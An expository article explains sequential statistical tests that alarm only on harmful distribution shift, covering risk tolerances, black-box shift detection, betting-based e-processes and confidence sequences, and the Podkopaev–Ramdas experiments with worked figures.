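# Sequential tests that raise an alarm only when a distribution shift is harmful

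## What makes a shift harmful rather than merely detectable?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to evaluate a machine-learning model and the data the model meets in use. Almost every deployed model undergoes it. For example, a hospital may replace its scanner, or winter may bring in patients of a kind missing from the summer's records. Many shifts leave the model about as accurate as before, but a few make it far less accurate. Tests for harmful shift monitor the incoming data and raise an alarm only on evidence that the model's performance has fallen by more than a margin agreed in advance. This margin distinguishes them from older methods, which react to any change in the data. The tests are also sequential, which means an operator may check them after every observation.

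### Risk, tolerance and the kinds of shift

The definitions start from a loss, a number that scores a single output of the model against the truth. For a classifier, the most common loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The risk is the expected loss over a distribution of cases, so with this loss it equals the share of cases the model gets wrong. The source is the distribution on which the developers assessed the model, and the target is the one it meets in deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, require only that the loss have an upper limit. Without a limit, a very rare and very large loss could dominate the true risk yet never appear in a sample, so the sample average would reveal little about the risk without further assumptions.

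The operator sets a tolerance in advance, which is how far the model's risk may rise above the source risk without warranting an alarm. A shift is harmful if it raises the risk by more than the tolerance. All other shifts are benign, including those that lower the risk.

An older classification sorts shifts by which part of the distribution has changed. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the usual definitions. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Under label shift, the label frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Under concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with a pneumonia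 classifier built in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. This is label shift if the disease has spread but still looks the same on an X-ray.

Real shifts often combine several of these kinds. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that an epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. A shift of any kind can be harmful or benign. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) note in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* that developers often design models to resist some shifts, by choosing an architecture that is insensitive to an object's position in the picture or by training on altered copies of the data. Such a model can still do well on inputs unlike any in its training set.

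### What an ordinary shift test detects

A statistical test compares a null hypothesis, under which no alarm is due, with an alternative hypothesis, under which one is. The false alarm rate, or type I error, is the probability that the test ever raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. The user caps this rate in advance, often at 5%. Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when the alternative is true, which in a test for harm means that the shift is harmful. An alarm counts as false only if the null hypothesis is true, so a test can stay within its cap and still alert its operator every day to changes that do not matter.

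The null hypothesis of an ordinary two-sample test is that the source and target distributions are the same. The test measures the difference between a sample from each and raises an alarm if that difference is larger than chance would produce under the null hypothesis. Such tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows, so they work badly on raw images or text. Lipton and colleagues therefore proposed black-box shift detection, which runs the deployed classifier on held-out source data and on the new inputs, then applies a standard test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to see whether the two sets of predictions differ in distribution. This method doesn't require true labels for the new inputs.

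The justification is a short algebraic argument. Suppose the shift is a label shift, every label in the target also occurs in the source, and the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of how often it gives each label to cases of each true class) is invertible. Then the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the true label frequencies have changed. For other kinds of shift, a change in the distribution of predictions still implies a change in the distribution of inputs, but unchanged predictions don't rule out a shift.

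None of this refers to how often the classifier is wrong, and that omission matters more as data accumulate. *REACT to NHST* (2023) cites the statistician Jacob Cohen's argument that an exact null hypothesis is always false in the real world, so a large enough sample will reject it. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) reproduces an example from Freeman. If 15 of 20 patients prefer one treatment to another, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this lopsided if patients have no preference) is 0.04. It is also 0.04 if 1,001,445 of 2,000,000 patients prefer it, a share of 50.07%.

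Shift tests also detect more shifts when they have more data. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried many combinations of tests and data summaries on simulated shifts in two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the objects of CIFAR-10. The best method was a version of black-box shift detection that uses the classifier's probabilities. It detected 19% of the shifts from 10 target images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. It missed slight rotations, translations and zooms at 20 images but detected them 93% of the time at 10,000. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated these measurements for three methods and found similar detection rates, with average deviations of 0.03 to 0.05 from the originals.

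Two of the shifts in *Failing Loudly* were real but harmless. One was in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of objects on a turntable. When the source held the views from one half of the turn and the target held those from the other half, the tests correctly detected a difference, but the classifier lost no accuracy. The tests also detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which were generally assumed to be a random split, and this shift did not harm the classifier either. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Hardly anybody would notice this by eye, but a direct comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is overwhelming evidence of a shift.

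Newer detectors also raise alarms on benign shifts. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen of them on fourteen pairs of source and target data, using two recent classifiers for tabular data. They set each detector to a 5% false alarm rate without shift. They counted the seven shifts that lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points as harmful and the other seven as benign. On five of the benign shifts, a test based on maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two samples, raised an alarm practically every time. On the Adult Income data, the model's accuracy *rose* by 9.4 points under the shift, yet twelve of the fifteen detectors, including black-box shift detection, raised an alarm every time. Nguyen and colleagues explain that accuracy changes only to the extent that the shift moves probability into or out of the region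 where the model errs, whereas a detector that monitors the inputs responds to movement anywhere.

Their dividing line of 4.8 points is the smallest drop they could reliably tell from noise with their sample size. It isn't based on how large a drop is acceptable. Two of the "benign" shifts caused drops of 4.4 and 4.5 points. An operator who tolerates a drop of at most 3 points would call both shifts harmful and the alarms on them correct.

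### The harm hypothesis

Podkopaev and Ramdas change the null hypothesis. In place of "source and target are equal" they put

target risk ≤ source risk + tolerance,

and the alternative is that the target risk exceeds this sum. A change in the inputs, however large and however certain, is now no ground for an alarm unless the risk has risen with it. The tolerance can also take the form of a percentage, so that the null hypothesis becomes: target risk ≤ (1 + tolerance) × source risk. Or the operator can drop the comparison with the source and fix a ceiling, for instance that accuracy must not fall below 80%.

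A simulation from their paper shows how the two kinds of null hypothesis come apart. Points in a plane belong to two classes. Each class forms a Gaussian cloud of unit variance, class 0 around −1 and class 1 around +1 on the horizontal axis, and the vertical position carries no information. Class 1 makes up 25% of the source. The best possible rule for the source predicts class 1 wherever that class is the likelier one given its frequency, which works out as every point to the right of (ln 3)/2, or about 0.55. A class 1 point lands on the wrong side of this line with probability 32.6%, a class 0 point with probability 6.1%. If π stands for the share of class 1, then

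risk = 0.326 π + 0.061 (1 − π).

At π = 25% this gives a source risk of about 12.7%. If the share of class 1 changes while the two clouds stay where they are, the shift is a pure label shift. The error rate within each class stays the same, so the risk rises linearly with π, by about 2.7 points for every 10 points of π. The risk drops to about 8.7% if class 1 falls to 10%, and doubles to about 26% if it rises to 75%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the shift becomes harmful when the share of class 1 rises above about 44%.

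Black-box shift detection compares how often the rule predicts class 1 in each sample. It does so for 21.4% of source points, 12.2% of points after the fall and 52.1% after the rise. A thousand points from each distribution are more than enough to detect either difference, so the two-sample test flags both the fall, which reduces errors, and the rise, which doubles them. With 100,000 points from each, it would usually flag even an increase in class 1's share from 25% to 26%, which adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the risk.

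Where harm begins depends on the form of the tolerance as well as on its size:

| Null hypothesis | Chosen value | Share of class 1 at which harm begins |
|---|---|---|
| Target risk ≤ source risk + tolerance | 5 points | 44% |
| Target risk ≤ (1 + tolerance) × source risk | 10% | 30% |
| Target risk ≤ fixed ceiling | 20% | 52% |

The additive and relative forms can classify the same shift differently. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a benign version of the simulation, with the clouds further apart, at −2 and +2, and with class 1 falling from 70% to 30%. The risk then rises from about 2.1% to 3.0%, which is negligible on the additive scale but a relative increase of more than 40%. The relative form is usually more sensible for rare failures. If a model fails in 0.1% of cases, an additive tolerance of 5 percentage points would let failures become about fifty times as common before any alarm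 was due. A fixed ceiling needs no estimate of the source risk, but a model that starts close to the ceiling can cross it after a very small shift.

A two-sample test can also include a tolerance if its null hypothesis allows a small distance between the distributions. *USAD* (2026) takes this approach to detecting adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. Its benign shift is CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of test images for the CIFAR-10 classes. Its two statistics flagged fewer than 10% of the benign batches and all of the attacked ones. However, distance is a poor measure of harm. In the Gaussian example, a fall in class 1 from 25% to zero and a rise from 25% to 50% move the distribution equally far in total variation, a common measure of distance, but the fall halves the risk while the rise takes it past the tolerance. CIFAR-10.1 is also a questionable example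 of a benign shift. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, which used other classifiers, moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 lowered accuracy by 12.4 points and counted as harmful.

A harm test looks for something close to what *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) calls practical inferiority, a harmful effect that reaches the chosen margin. The burden of proof is on harm, so the test raises no alarm while the evidence is thin. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, particularly early on. Medical statisticians often want the opposite burden of proof. In an equivalence test, as *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) explains, the null hypothesis is that the difference is unacceptably large, and the researcher has to prove that it is small.

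### What the choice of loss and tolerance leaves open

Someone who knows how serious the errors are has to set the tolerance, because statistics cannot determine it. They have to do so before the data arrive, since a margin chosen afterwards can turn any result into the desired one. The loss has to be chosen in the same way. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow a different weight for each class, which they consider more relevant where the stakes are high or one class is rare. Suppose that class 1 in the Gaussian example is a disease, and that missing it is five times as bad as a false positive. With a relative tolerance of 40%, harm begins when class 1's share reaches 44% under the plain error rate, and between 36% and 37% under the weighted loss.

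Some rises in risk are expected, and the operator may not want an alarm for them. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a model that identifies animals in photographs taken by day and by night. Its accuracy may well dip every night. A test with a tight tolerance will then raise an alarm for the expected dip, while a test with a tolerance wide enough to ignore it will also miss a real fault of the same size during the day. Cobb and Van Looveren suggest testing only for differences that a stated context, such as the hour, does not account for.

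An average can also hide harm to a small group. If a group makes up 2% of cases and the model's error rate on it goes from 10% to 60%, the overall risk rises by only one point. Under a tolerance of 5 points, the error rate on a group that makes up less than 5% of cases could go from 0% to 100% without making the null hypothesis false, so any alarm would be false, however much data the test had. Similarly, when class 1 falls to 10% of cases in the simulation, the rule still misses nearly a third of class 1, and the risk improves only because fewer such cases come in. An operator who cares about a particular group has to identify it beforehand and either give it more weight in the loss or monitor its risk separately.

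## How can a test be checked after every observation without piling up false alarms?

An ordinary statistical test keeps its false alarm rate only if the tester looks at the data once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. People who monitor a model check the data after every case, or every morning, and stop when something seems wrong, which statisticians call optional stopping. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, so a 5% rate per check can grow into a much higher overall rate over a year.

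### Repeated looks at a coin

Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrate the effect with a simulated coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Their ordinary lower bound for this rate is the sample average minus 1.28 standard errors. At any one sample size, the bound should be above the true rate about 10% of the time. When it is, a monitor designed to detect rates above 60% would raise a false alarm.

For each of 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000, they first drew 100 fresh sets of flips and checked the bound once per set. The bound's failure rate stayed within the allowed 10%. Then they drew 1,000 sequences of 1,000 flips, recomputed the bound as the flips came in, and counted a sequence as a failure from the first time its bound was too high. The share of failures soon passed 10%. With a lower bound built from bets, explained below, the failure rate stayed within 10% under both ways of checking.

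Even two checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the tester checks after 20 flips and again after 1,000. The two averages share only 20 flips, so their errors are nearly independent, and the normal approximation puts the chance of at least one false alarm at about 19%. More checks in between raise that chance further. With unlimited monitoring a false alarm is certain, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the average will at some point differ from the truth by more than any fixed number of standard errors.

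The standard fix, a Bonferroni correction, splits the allowed 10% chance of a false alarm among the looks. If the looks have no planned end, the shares must shrink quickly enough to add up to 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried halving the share at every look, and also tried making the share at the i-th look proportional to 1/i². Both splits greatly reduce the test's power. A single look at 1,000 flips needs a margin of about 0.020 between the average and the bound. With a look after every 25 flips, the 1/i² split needs about 0.061 at that point and the halving split about 0.114. More flips barely help the halving split, whose margin is already about 0.115 after 250 flips. If the tester looks after every flip, the 1/i² margin at 1,000 flips is about 0.082, and a rise of 7 points would probably still be undetected.

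The correction is wasteful because it doesn't account for the data that successive looks share. The averages after 999 and 1,000 flips are almost the same, but the correction counts the second look as a new experiment.

### Wald's test

Abraham Wald published a better solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two fully specified hypotheses by their likelihood ratio, the probability of the data so far under the alternative hypothesis divided by the probability of the same data under the null hypothesis.

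Suppose a model should break some rule in at most 2% of cases, and the operator fears that the rate has risen to 5%. Each violation multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and each clean case multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. Wald's test stops in favour of the alternative when the ratio reaches an upper limit and in favour of the null hypothesis when it falls to a lower one. A monitor can drop the lower limit and keep testing however low the ratio falls.

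Wald's test requires the tester to know the probability of every possible observation under both hypotheses. If a loss is either 0 or 1, the rate of 1s determines these probabilities, but the average of a graded loss, such as a severity score between 0 and 1, does not. The average could be 0.02 because every case scores 0.02, because 2% of cases score 1 and the rest score 0, or in countless other ways. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that extensions of Wald's test can handle hypotheses containing many distributions but still require the tester to know how the test statistic is distributed. They wanted a test that assumes only that the losses are bounded.

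### A bettor who cannot expect to win

Such a test can be built on a game. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, imagine a statistician who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. Before each case, the bettor chooses a number λ, using only what earlier cases have shown. The loss z, between 0 and 1, then comes in, and for a limit of 2% the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

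1 + λ(z − 0.02).

λ must lie between 0 and 1/0.02 = 50, so that wealth never becomes negative. If the expected loss is at most 0.02, the expected multiplier is at most 1 for every permitted λ. This is true of any distribution of losses with such a mean, so the tester no longer needs to know the distribution. The bettor may win for a while by luck, but no strategy can make wealth grow on average while the null hypothesis is true.

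Ville's inequality, from Jean Ville's thesis of 1939, turns this into a cap on false alarms: under the null hypothesis, the probability that wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof is short. Let the bettor play at most T rounds, and stop betting as soon as wealth reaches 1/α. Stopping is the same as choosing λ = 0 from then on, so expected wealth at the end of round T is still at most 1. That wealth is at least 1/α if the bettor reached the goal and at least 0 otherwise. Therefore

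1 ≥ expected final wealth ≥ (1/α) × probability of reaching 1/α within T rounds,

and the probability is at most α. T was arbitrary, so the cap holds however long the game goes on.

For a false alarm rate of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20. The operator can check as often as they like, because the 5% limits the chance of a false alarm across all the checks combined. This limit doesn't hold if the bettor goes broke and starts again with a wealth of 1, since that is a second test with its own 5%, or if the bettor picks λ after seeing the loss.

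*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) places this in a general theory. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. An e-process is the sequential version, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null is at most 1 whenever the tester stops. The bettor's wealth is an example. The names are only a few years old, but the idea goes back to Ville and Wald. E-processes also include cases in which no single wealth process works. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas explain that it is enough that, for each distribution in the null hypothesis, the process never exceeds the wealth of some bettor who cannot expect to win under that distribution, and this bettor can differ from one distribution to the next.

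### How much to bet

The cap on false alarms holds for any permitted λ, but power depends heavily on the choice. Wealth is a product of many multipliers, so over a long run its growth depends on the average *logarithm* of the multiplier. Ramdas and Wang find the best λ by maximising this average under the alternative. It is the value at which the expectation of (z − 0.02)/(1 + λ(z − 0.02)) is zero. For a loss of 0 or 1 and a true rate of 5%, this gives

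λ = (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 1.53.

Each violation then multiplies wealth by 2.5 and each clean case by about 0.97. These are exactly the factors in Wald's test, so starting from bets works as well as starting from likelihoods. On each case, the bettor stakes about 3% of current wealth on a bet that pays 50 times the stake if a violation occurs, and keeps the rest in cash.

At a true rate of 5%, the average logarithm is

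0.05 × ln 2.5 + 0.95 × ln 0.969 ≈ 0.0163,

so wealth typically grows by 1.6% per case. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, and 3.00/0.0163 gives roughly 184 cases until the alarm. This is an approximation, since wealth can jump past 20 when a violation comes in. Allowing for the jump, the expected number lies between 184 and 240. Individual runs vary widely around it. Four violations in a row at the start would raise an alarm at once, because 2.5⁴ is about 39. After 200 cases with 10 violations, wealth stands at about 26. With 4 violations, as expected at a rate of 2%, it is below 0.1.

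A bettor can also bet too much. With λ = 10, a violation multiplies wealth by 10.8 and a clean case multiplies it by 0.8. At a true violation rate of 5%, the expected multiplier is 1.3, but a few very lucky runs account for that high average. The average logarithm of the multiplier is −0.093, so typical wealth shrinks by about 9% per case, and most bettors are ruined even though the null hypothesis is false. At this violation rate, typical wealth breaks even when λ is about 4.

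The right λ depends on the true rate, which the bettor doesn't know. The same growth-rate approximation gives the following figures for other rates:

| True rate | Best λ | Cases to wealth 20 with the best λ | Cases to wealth 20 with λ = 1.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.51 | 1,350 | wealth tends to shrink |
| 4% | 1.02 | 378 | 440 |
| 5% | 1.53 | 184 | 184 |
| 10% | 4.08 | 36 | 47 |

A λ chosen to detect a rise to 5% also works well for larger rises but may never detect a rise to 3%. One remedy is to divide the starting wealth equally among three bettors, with λ at 0.51, 1.53 and 4.08. Their total wealth is also an e-process, and it is always at least a third of what the best bettor would have had alone. At a true rate of 5%, splitting the wealth increases the approximate time to an alarm from 184 cases to at most 252. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures, and often spread the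 wealth over a continuous range of λ.

The other remedy is to learn λ from past cases. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe several ways to do this. One of the simplest sets λ to the estimated excess over the limit, divided by the sum of the estimated variance and the square of that excess. This is quick to compute but sets λ too low when violations are rare. At a true violation rate of 5%, even with perfect estimates, λ would settle at about 0.62 and the test would take about 252 cases to raise an alarm. A poor learning rule can delay the alarm, but it can't raise the false alarm rate if it uses only past cases.

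### From bets to confidence sequences

A test against one limit gives a yes or no, but an operator usually also wants to know how high the rate is. The same betting game can be used to estimate it. For each value m between 0 and 1, a separate bettor plays against the hypothesis that the mean is m, and we discard m once that bettor's wealth reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the bettor playing against the true mean reaches 1/α with probability at most α. So with probability at least 1 − α, the true mean is never discarded.

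The values that remain form a confidence sequence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines this as a series of confidence sets that all contain their targets at once with the stated probability. If every bettor bets that the mean is higher than m, the result is a lower bound that holds at all times. In the example with 10 violations in 200 cases, using λ = 1.53 for every m, the 95% lower bound is about 2.1%. This is just above the 2% limit, as it must be, because the bettor against 2% has passed a wealth of 20. A deployed model can therefore be tested by comparing such a bound with the model's permitted risk.

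With λ fixed at 1.53 and a true rate of 5%, the lower bound never settles above about 3.1%, however many cases come in, because the bets against values between 3.1% and 5% are too large for their small advantage. Howard and colleagues point out the same defect in confidence sequences derived from Wald's test with a single alternative. Mixtures avoid this defect, as do bets that shrink over time.

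These guarantees make the intervals wider than ordinary ones. Howard and colleagues constructed a sequence that stays within twice the width of the ordinary fixed-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. The user has to choose the sample size at which it should be tightest. For one standard 95% mixture, the margin is about 3.0 standard errors at the chosen size and 3.6 at a hundred times that size, compared with 1.96 for an interval that is valid at only one look. In the coin example, the one-sided 90% version tuned for 1,000 flips has a margin of about 0.039 at 1,000 flips. That is about half the 0.082 required by the Bonferroni correction, and the tester can still look after every flip.

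### Why variance matters for rare events

The main families of confidence sequences differ in how they update wealth. The oldest form builds on Hoeffding's inequality and multiplies wealth by exp(λ(z − m) − λ²/8). The λ²/8 term allows for a variance of 0.25, the largest that a loss between 0 and 1 can have. A loss that is 1 in 2% of cases and 0 otherwise has a variance of only about 0.02, so subtracting λ²/8 slows the growth of wealth more than necessary.

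In the example, with a limit of 2% and a true rate of 5%, the best λ for this form of bet is 0.12. If the true rate is instead exactly 2%, a bettor using this λ loses about 0.17% of wealth per case on average. After 1,664 cases, expected wealth is about 0.06, where a fair game would have kept it at 1. This loss makes false alarms rarer than the operator asked for, but it also delays true alarms.

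Empirical-Bernstein forms replace the fixed term with one based on the squared distance between each loss and a prediction made beforehand, such as the average of the earlier losses. Their width therefore adapts to the actual variance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that, for a fixed sample size and independent draws from one distribution, the half-width of their version approaches σ√(2 ln(2/α)/n), where σ is the true standard deviation, which the user needn't know. When σ is at its maximum of 1/2, this equals Hoeffding's half-width, and for rare events it is far smaller.

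The direct bet, 1 + λ(z − m), includes no penalty term, and it is exactly fair when each loss has mean m given the past. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also prove that every non-negative process that starts at 1 and is fair under all such distributions is a product of these bets, for some rule for choosing λ.

The growth-rate approximation shows what this is worth when each form uses its best λ:

| Limit and true rate | Hoeffding | Empirical-Bernstein | Direct bet |
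|---|---|---|---|
| 2% against 5% | 1,664 cases | 444 cases | 184 cases |
| 0.1% against 0.2% | 1.5 million cases | 16,000 cases | 7,700 cases |

For a failure that should happen once in a thousand cases, Hoeffding's form is practically useless. The figures make all three forms look better than they would be in practice, because they assume the best λ, which nobody knows in advance. The advantage of betting shrinks when errors are common. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas with a risk of about 26%, the betting bound was generally tighter than a mixture form of the empirical-Bernstein bound only at small sample sizes.

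### When the mean itself changes

Confidence sequences based on direct bets assume that every loss has the same mean given the past, but the rest of the distribution may change. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas tested theirs on data chosen to make the betting strategies perform poorly. The first 250 draws had a low variance of about 0.012, and later draws had the maximum variance of 0.25, all with a mean of 1/2. The betting intervals shrank more slowly after the switch, but they remained valid and tended to be tighter than the Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein intervals.

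If the mean changes over time, it is no longer obvious what the interval should contain. A natural target is the running risk, the average of the risks at all time steps so far. Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein sequences that adjust λ as they go don't estimate this average, because they weight each loss by its λ. Suppose the weights fall as one over the square root of the case number, which is roughly the recommended rule for Hoeffding's form apart from a slowly changing factor. The first 500 of 1,000 cases then carry about 70% of the weight. If the violation rate is 4% in the first half and zero in the second, the running risk is 2%, but the weighted average centres on 2.8%. With enough data, a lower bound built around the weighted average would exceed the true running risk.

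The conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein sequence of Howard and colleagues solves this by averaging over many values of λ. Each value stays fixed throughout, so every loss has equal weight. Howard and colleagues chose the mixing distribution to keep the average easy to compute. The bound covers the running risk even if every case has a different mean, and it was the only one valid under drift among those that Podkopaev and Ramdas compared. However, it has no closed formula, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found their own empirical-Bernstein version over 500 times faster to compute. The conjugate-mixture bound also adapts only to the variance, so in the 2% against 5% example it would need more than the 444 cases in the table.

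A direct bet against a fixed limit can still be valid when the mean changes, but for the narrower null hypothesis that every case's expected loss, given the past, is at most 2%. Under that hypothesis, each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1, so the false alarm guarantee holds however the expected loss varies below the limit. If the expected loss sometimes exceeds 2% while the running risk stays below it, a bettor who learns when to raise λ can increase their wealth. The resulting alarm is correct if the operator wants the limit to hold at every moment, but false if the operator cares only about the average.

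## How does a test track risk when true labels arrive?

If someone eventually finds out whether each output was right, the operator can calculate the losses directly. A test for harmful shift then needs only two confidence bounds. Podkopaev and Ramdas published this method in 2022, and later tests extend it.

### Two bounds and an alarm line

The operator chooses a loss, a tolerance and a false alarm rate δ, and splits δ into a part for the source, δ_S, and a part for the target, δ_T. Podkopaev and Ramdas typically give each half. The test then has three steps:

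1. Before deployment, calculate the losses on a labelled holdout set from the source, which played no part in training. From these, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the source risk. The probability that U is too low is at most δ_S.
2. In deployment, update a lower bound L on the target risk after each labelled case, using a confidence sequence. The probability that L is *ever* too high is at most δ_T.
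3. Raise an alarm as soon as L exceeds U + tolerance.

The alarm line is U + tolerance, and it stays fixed throughout deployment. An ordinary confidence bound is enough for U because the holdout set has a fixed size and the operator uses it once. With a relative tolerance, the alarm line is (1 + tolerance) × U. With a fixed ceiling, the alarm line is the ceiling, so the operator needs no source bound and can use all of δ for the target bound.

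The proof that false alarms stay within δ takes one line. Suppose the shift is benign, so the target risk is at most the source risk plus the tolerance. If neither bound is wrong, then at every time

L ≤ target risk ≤ source risk + tolerance ≤ U + tolerance,

and the test raises no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires either that U is below the source risk or that L at some time exceeds the target risk. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most δ_S + δ_T = δ, whether or not the two errors are independent. The same argument works for a relative tolerance, with source risk and U both multiplied by (1 + tolerance).

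The guarantee accounts for random variation in both the holdout sample and the stream. If an unusually easy holdout set makes U too low, the risk under a benign shift can be above the alarm line, and the test will then certainly raise a false alarm given enough data. Restarting the test with the same U repeats the error.

### The running risk

So far the target risk has been a single number, but the target itself often drifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas then test the running risk:

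running risk at time t = (1/t) × (expected loss of case 1 + … + expected loss of case t).

Each case may come from a different distribution. The null hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds the source risk plus the tolerance, and the alternative is that it exceeds this sum at some time. The proof still holds if L is a lower bound on the running risk at all times simultaneously.

As explained earlier, bounds from direct bets don't meet this condition, but the conjugate-mixture sequence of Howard and colleagues does. It doesn't require independent cases either, and the theorem behind it also yields a closed formula. Let V be the sum of the squared differences between each loss and the average of the losses before it, or 1 if that sum is smaller. For losses between 0 and 1, a 95% confidence sequence for the running risk is then

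average loss ± [1.7 √(V (ln ln 2V + 3.8)) + 3.4 ln ln 2V + 13] / t.

Each side fails with probability at most 2.5%, so the lower side can serve as L. If 10% of the first 1,000 cases are errors, V is about 90 and the margin is 5.6 percentage points. A conjugate mixture tuned for that sample size would have a margin of roughly 3 percentage points. Howard and colleagues recommend the closed form only where simplicity is essential. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives a newer formula that also adapts to the variance and tracks a drifting mean.

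*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the test to models that keep updating themselves after deployment. The lower bound uses the loss of whichever version of the model handled each case, and the alarm rule stays the same.

### What a small assessment set costs

Suppose a model made 30 errors on 1,000 holdout cases, and the operator tolerates a rise of 2 points. If the true source risk equals the 3% estimate, harm begins at a target risk of 5%. The alarm line is higher because U includes a margin in case the holdout sample understates the source risk. Hoeffding's upper bound sets this margin at √(ln(1/δ_S)/2n), where n is the number of holdout cases. With δ_S = 2.5%, the margin is √(3.69/2,000), or about 4.3 points, so U is about 7.3% and the alarm line is about 9.3%.

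If the error rate triples to 9%, the probability that this test ever raises an alarm is at most 2.5%. More deployment data can't help, because the uncertainty comes from the assessment set. Giving the source a larger part of δ doesn't help much either. With δ_S at 4% and δ_T at 1%, the margin only falls to 4.0 points.

Most of the margin is unnecessary, because Hoeffding's bound does not account for the low variance of rare errors. A bound built from direct bets gives a U of about 4.7% if the bettor uses the best constant λ. For a loss of 0 or 1, the operator can also use the exact binomial bound, which is about 4.3%. Hoeffding's bound would be this close to the estimate only with more than 11,000 holdout cases.

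The table shows how each choice affects the alarm line and the approximate number of labelled cases before an alarm. The case counts assume direct bets with the best λ on the target side and a total false alarm rate of 5%.

| Source bound | U | Alarm line | Cases if target risk is 8% | Cases if target risk is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 7.3% | 9.3% | usually no alarm | 920 |
| Direct bets | 4.7% | 6.7% | 2,900 | 200 |
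| Exact binomial | 4.3% | 6.3% | 1,600 | 165 |
| None (fixed ceiling of 5%) | – | 5% | 370 | 80 |

The remaining 1.3 points in the exact bound reflect uncertainty about the true source risk. A model with a true source risk of 4.2% could by luck have made only 30 errors, and its risk would have to pass 6.2% before a shift counted as harmful. Testing against a fixed ceiling avoids this problem because it checks only whether the risk is too high, not whether it has risen. If the true source risk was already 5.1%, a ceiling of 5% will eventually lead to an alarm without any shift. That alarm is correct if the operator has an independent reason for the ceiling, but misleading if they set it by adding 2 points to the estimated source risk.

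The choice of bound matters even more when failures are rare. After no failures in 1,000 cases, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 0.37%, while Hoeffding's is 4.3%.

### The experiments

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on the Gaussian simulation described earlier, in which class 1 makes up 25% of the source and the source risk is about 12.7%. They set the tolerance at 5 percentage points and used 1,000 source cases, which put U about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated source risk. For each of 20 target shares of class 1, from 10% to 90%, they drew 40 batches of 50 cases and repeated this 250 times. Tests with variance-adaptive bounds detected more of the harmful shifts, and with fewer cases, than tests with Hoeffding's bound, and betting bounds gave the most powerful test.

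Even with the better bounds, source uncertainty means the test can miss some harmful shifts. Harm begins when class 1 reaches 44% of cases, but the alarm threshold is a risk of about 20.2%, which corresponds to a class 1 share of 53%. Just above that share, alarms are still slow. If the lower bound lies three standard errors below the average, as for a well-tuned mixture, the test needs about 500 cases when class 1 makes up 75% of the target. At 60%, it needs nearly 5,000, more than the 2,000 in each run.

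In a drifting version, the share of class 1 started at 25% and rose by 10 points after every 200 cases until it reached 85%. The test with the conjugate-mixture bound consistently detected the harmful increase in the running risk. The expected loss of a new case passes the tolerated level at case 401, but the running risk passes it only at about case 950 because it is an average that still includes the earlier cases.

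Podkopaev and Ramdas also simulated a harmful covariate shift. Half the points lay near the centre of a circle and half near its edge, and the label depended only on the distance from the centre. In the source, the outer points covered only a third of the circle, so a straight line separated the classes well. In the target, they covered the whole circle, and the same line misclassified many of them. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a logistic regression on 200 examples and calculated U from another 100. With a tolerance of 10 points, the test detected the shift after a small number of cases.

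The image experiments used betting bounds for the source and conjugate-mixture bounds for the target. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small convolutional network on clean MNIST digits, then fed it batches of 50 digits, either clean or from MNIST-C, a set of corrupted versions. They set the tolerance at 10 points and ran the test 50 times for each kind of input. Clean digits caused no loss of performance. The corruptions included motion blur, a zigzag drawn across the digit, and translation, which moves the digit within the picture. Of these three, only translation was consistently harmful, though it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained five networks to check this result, and translation was harmful to all of them.

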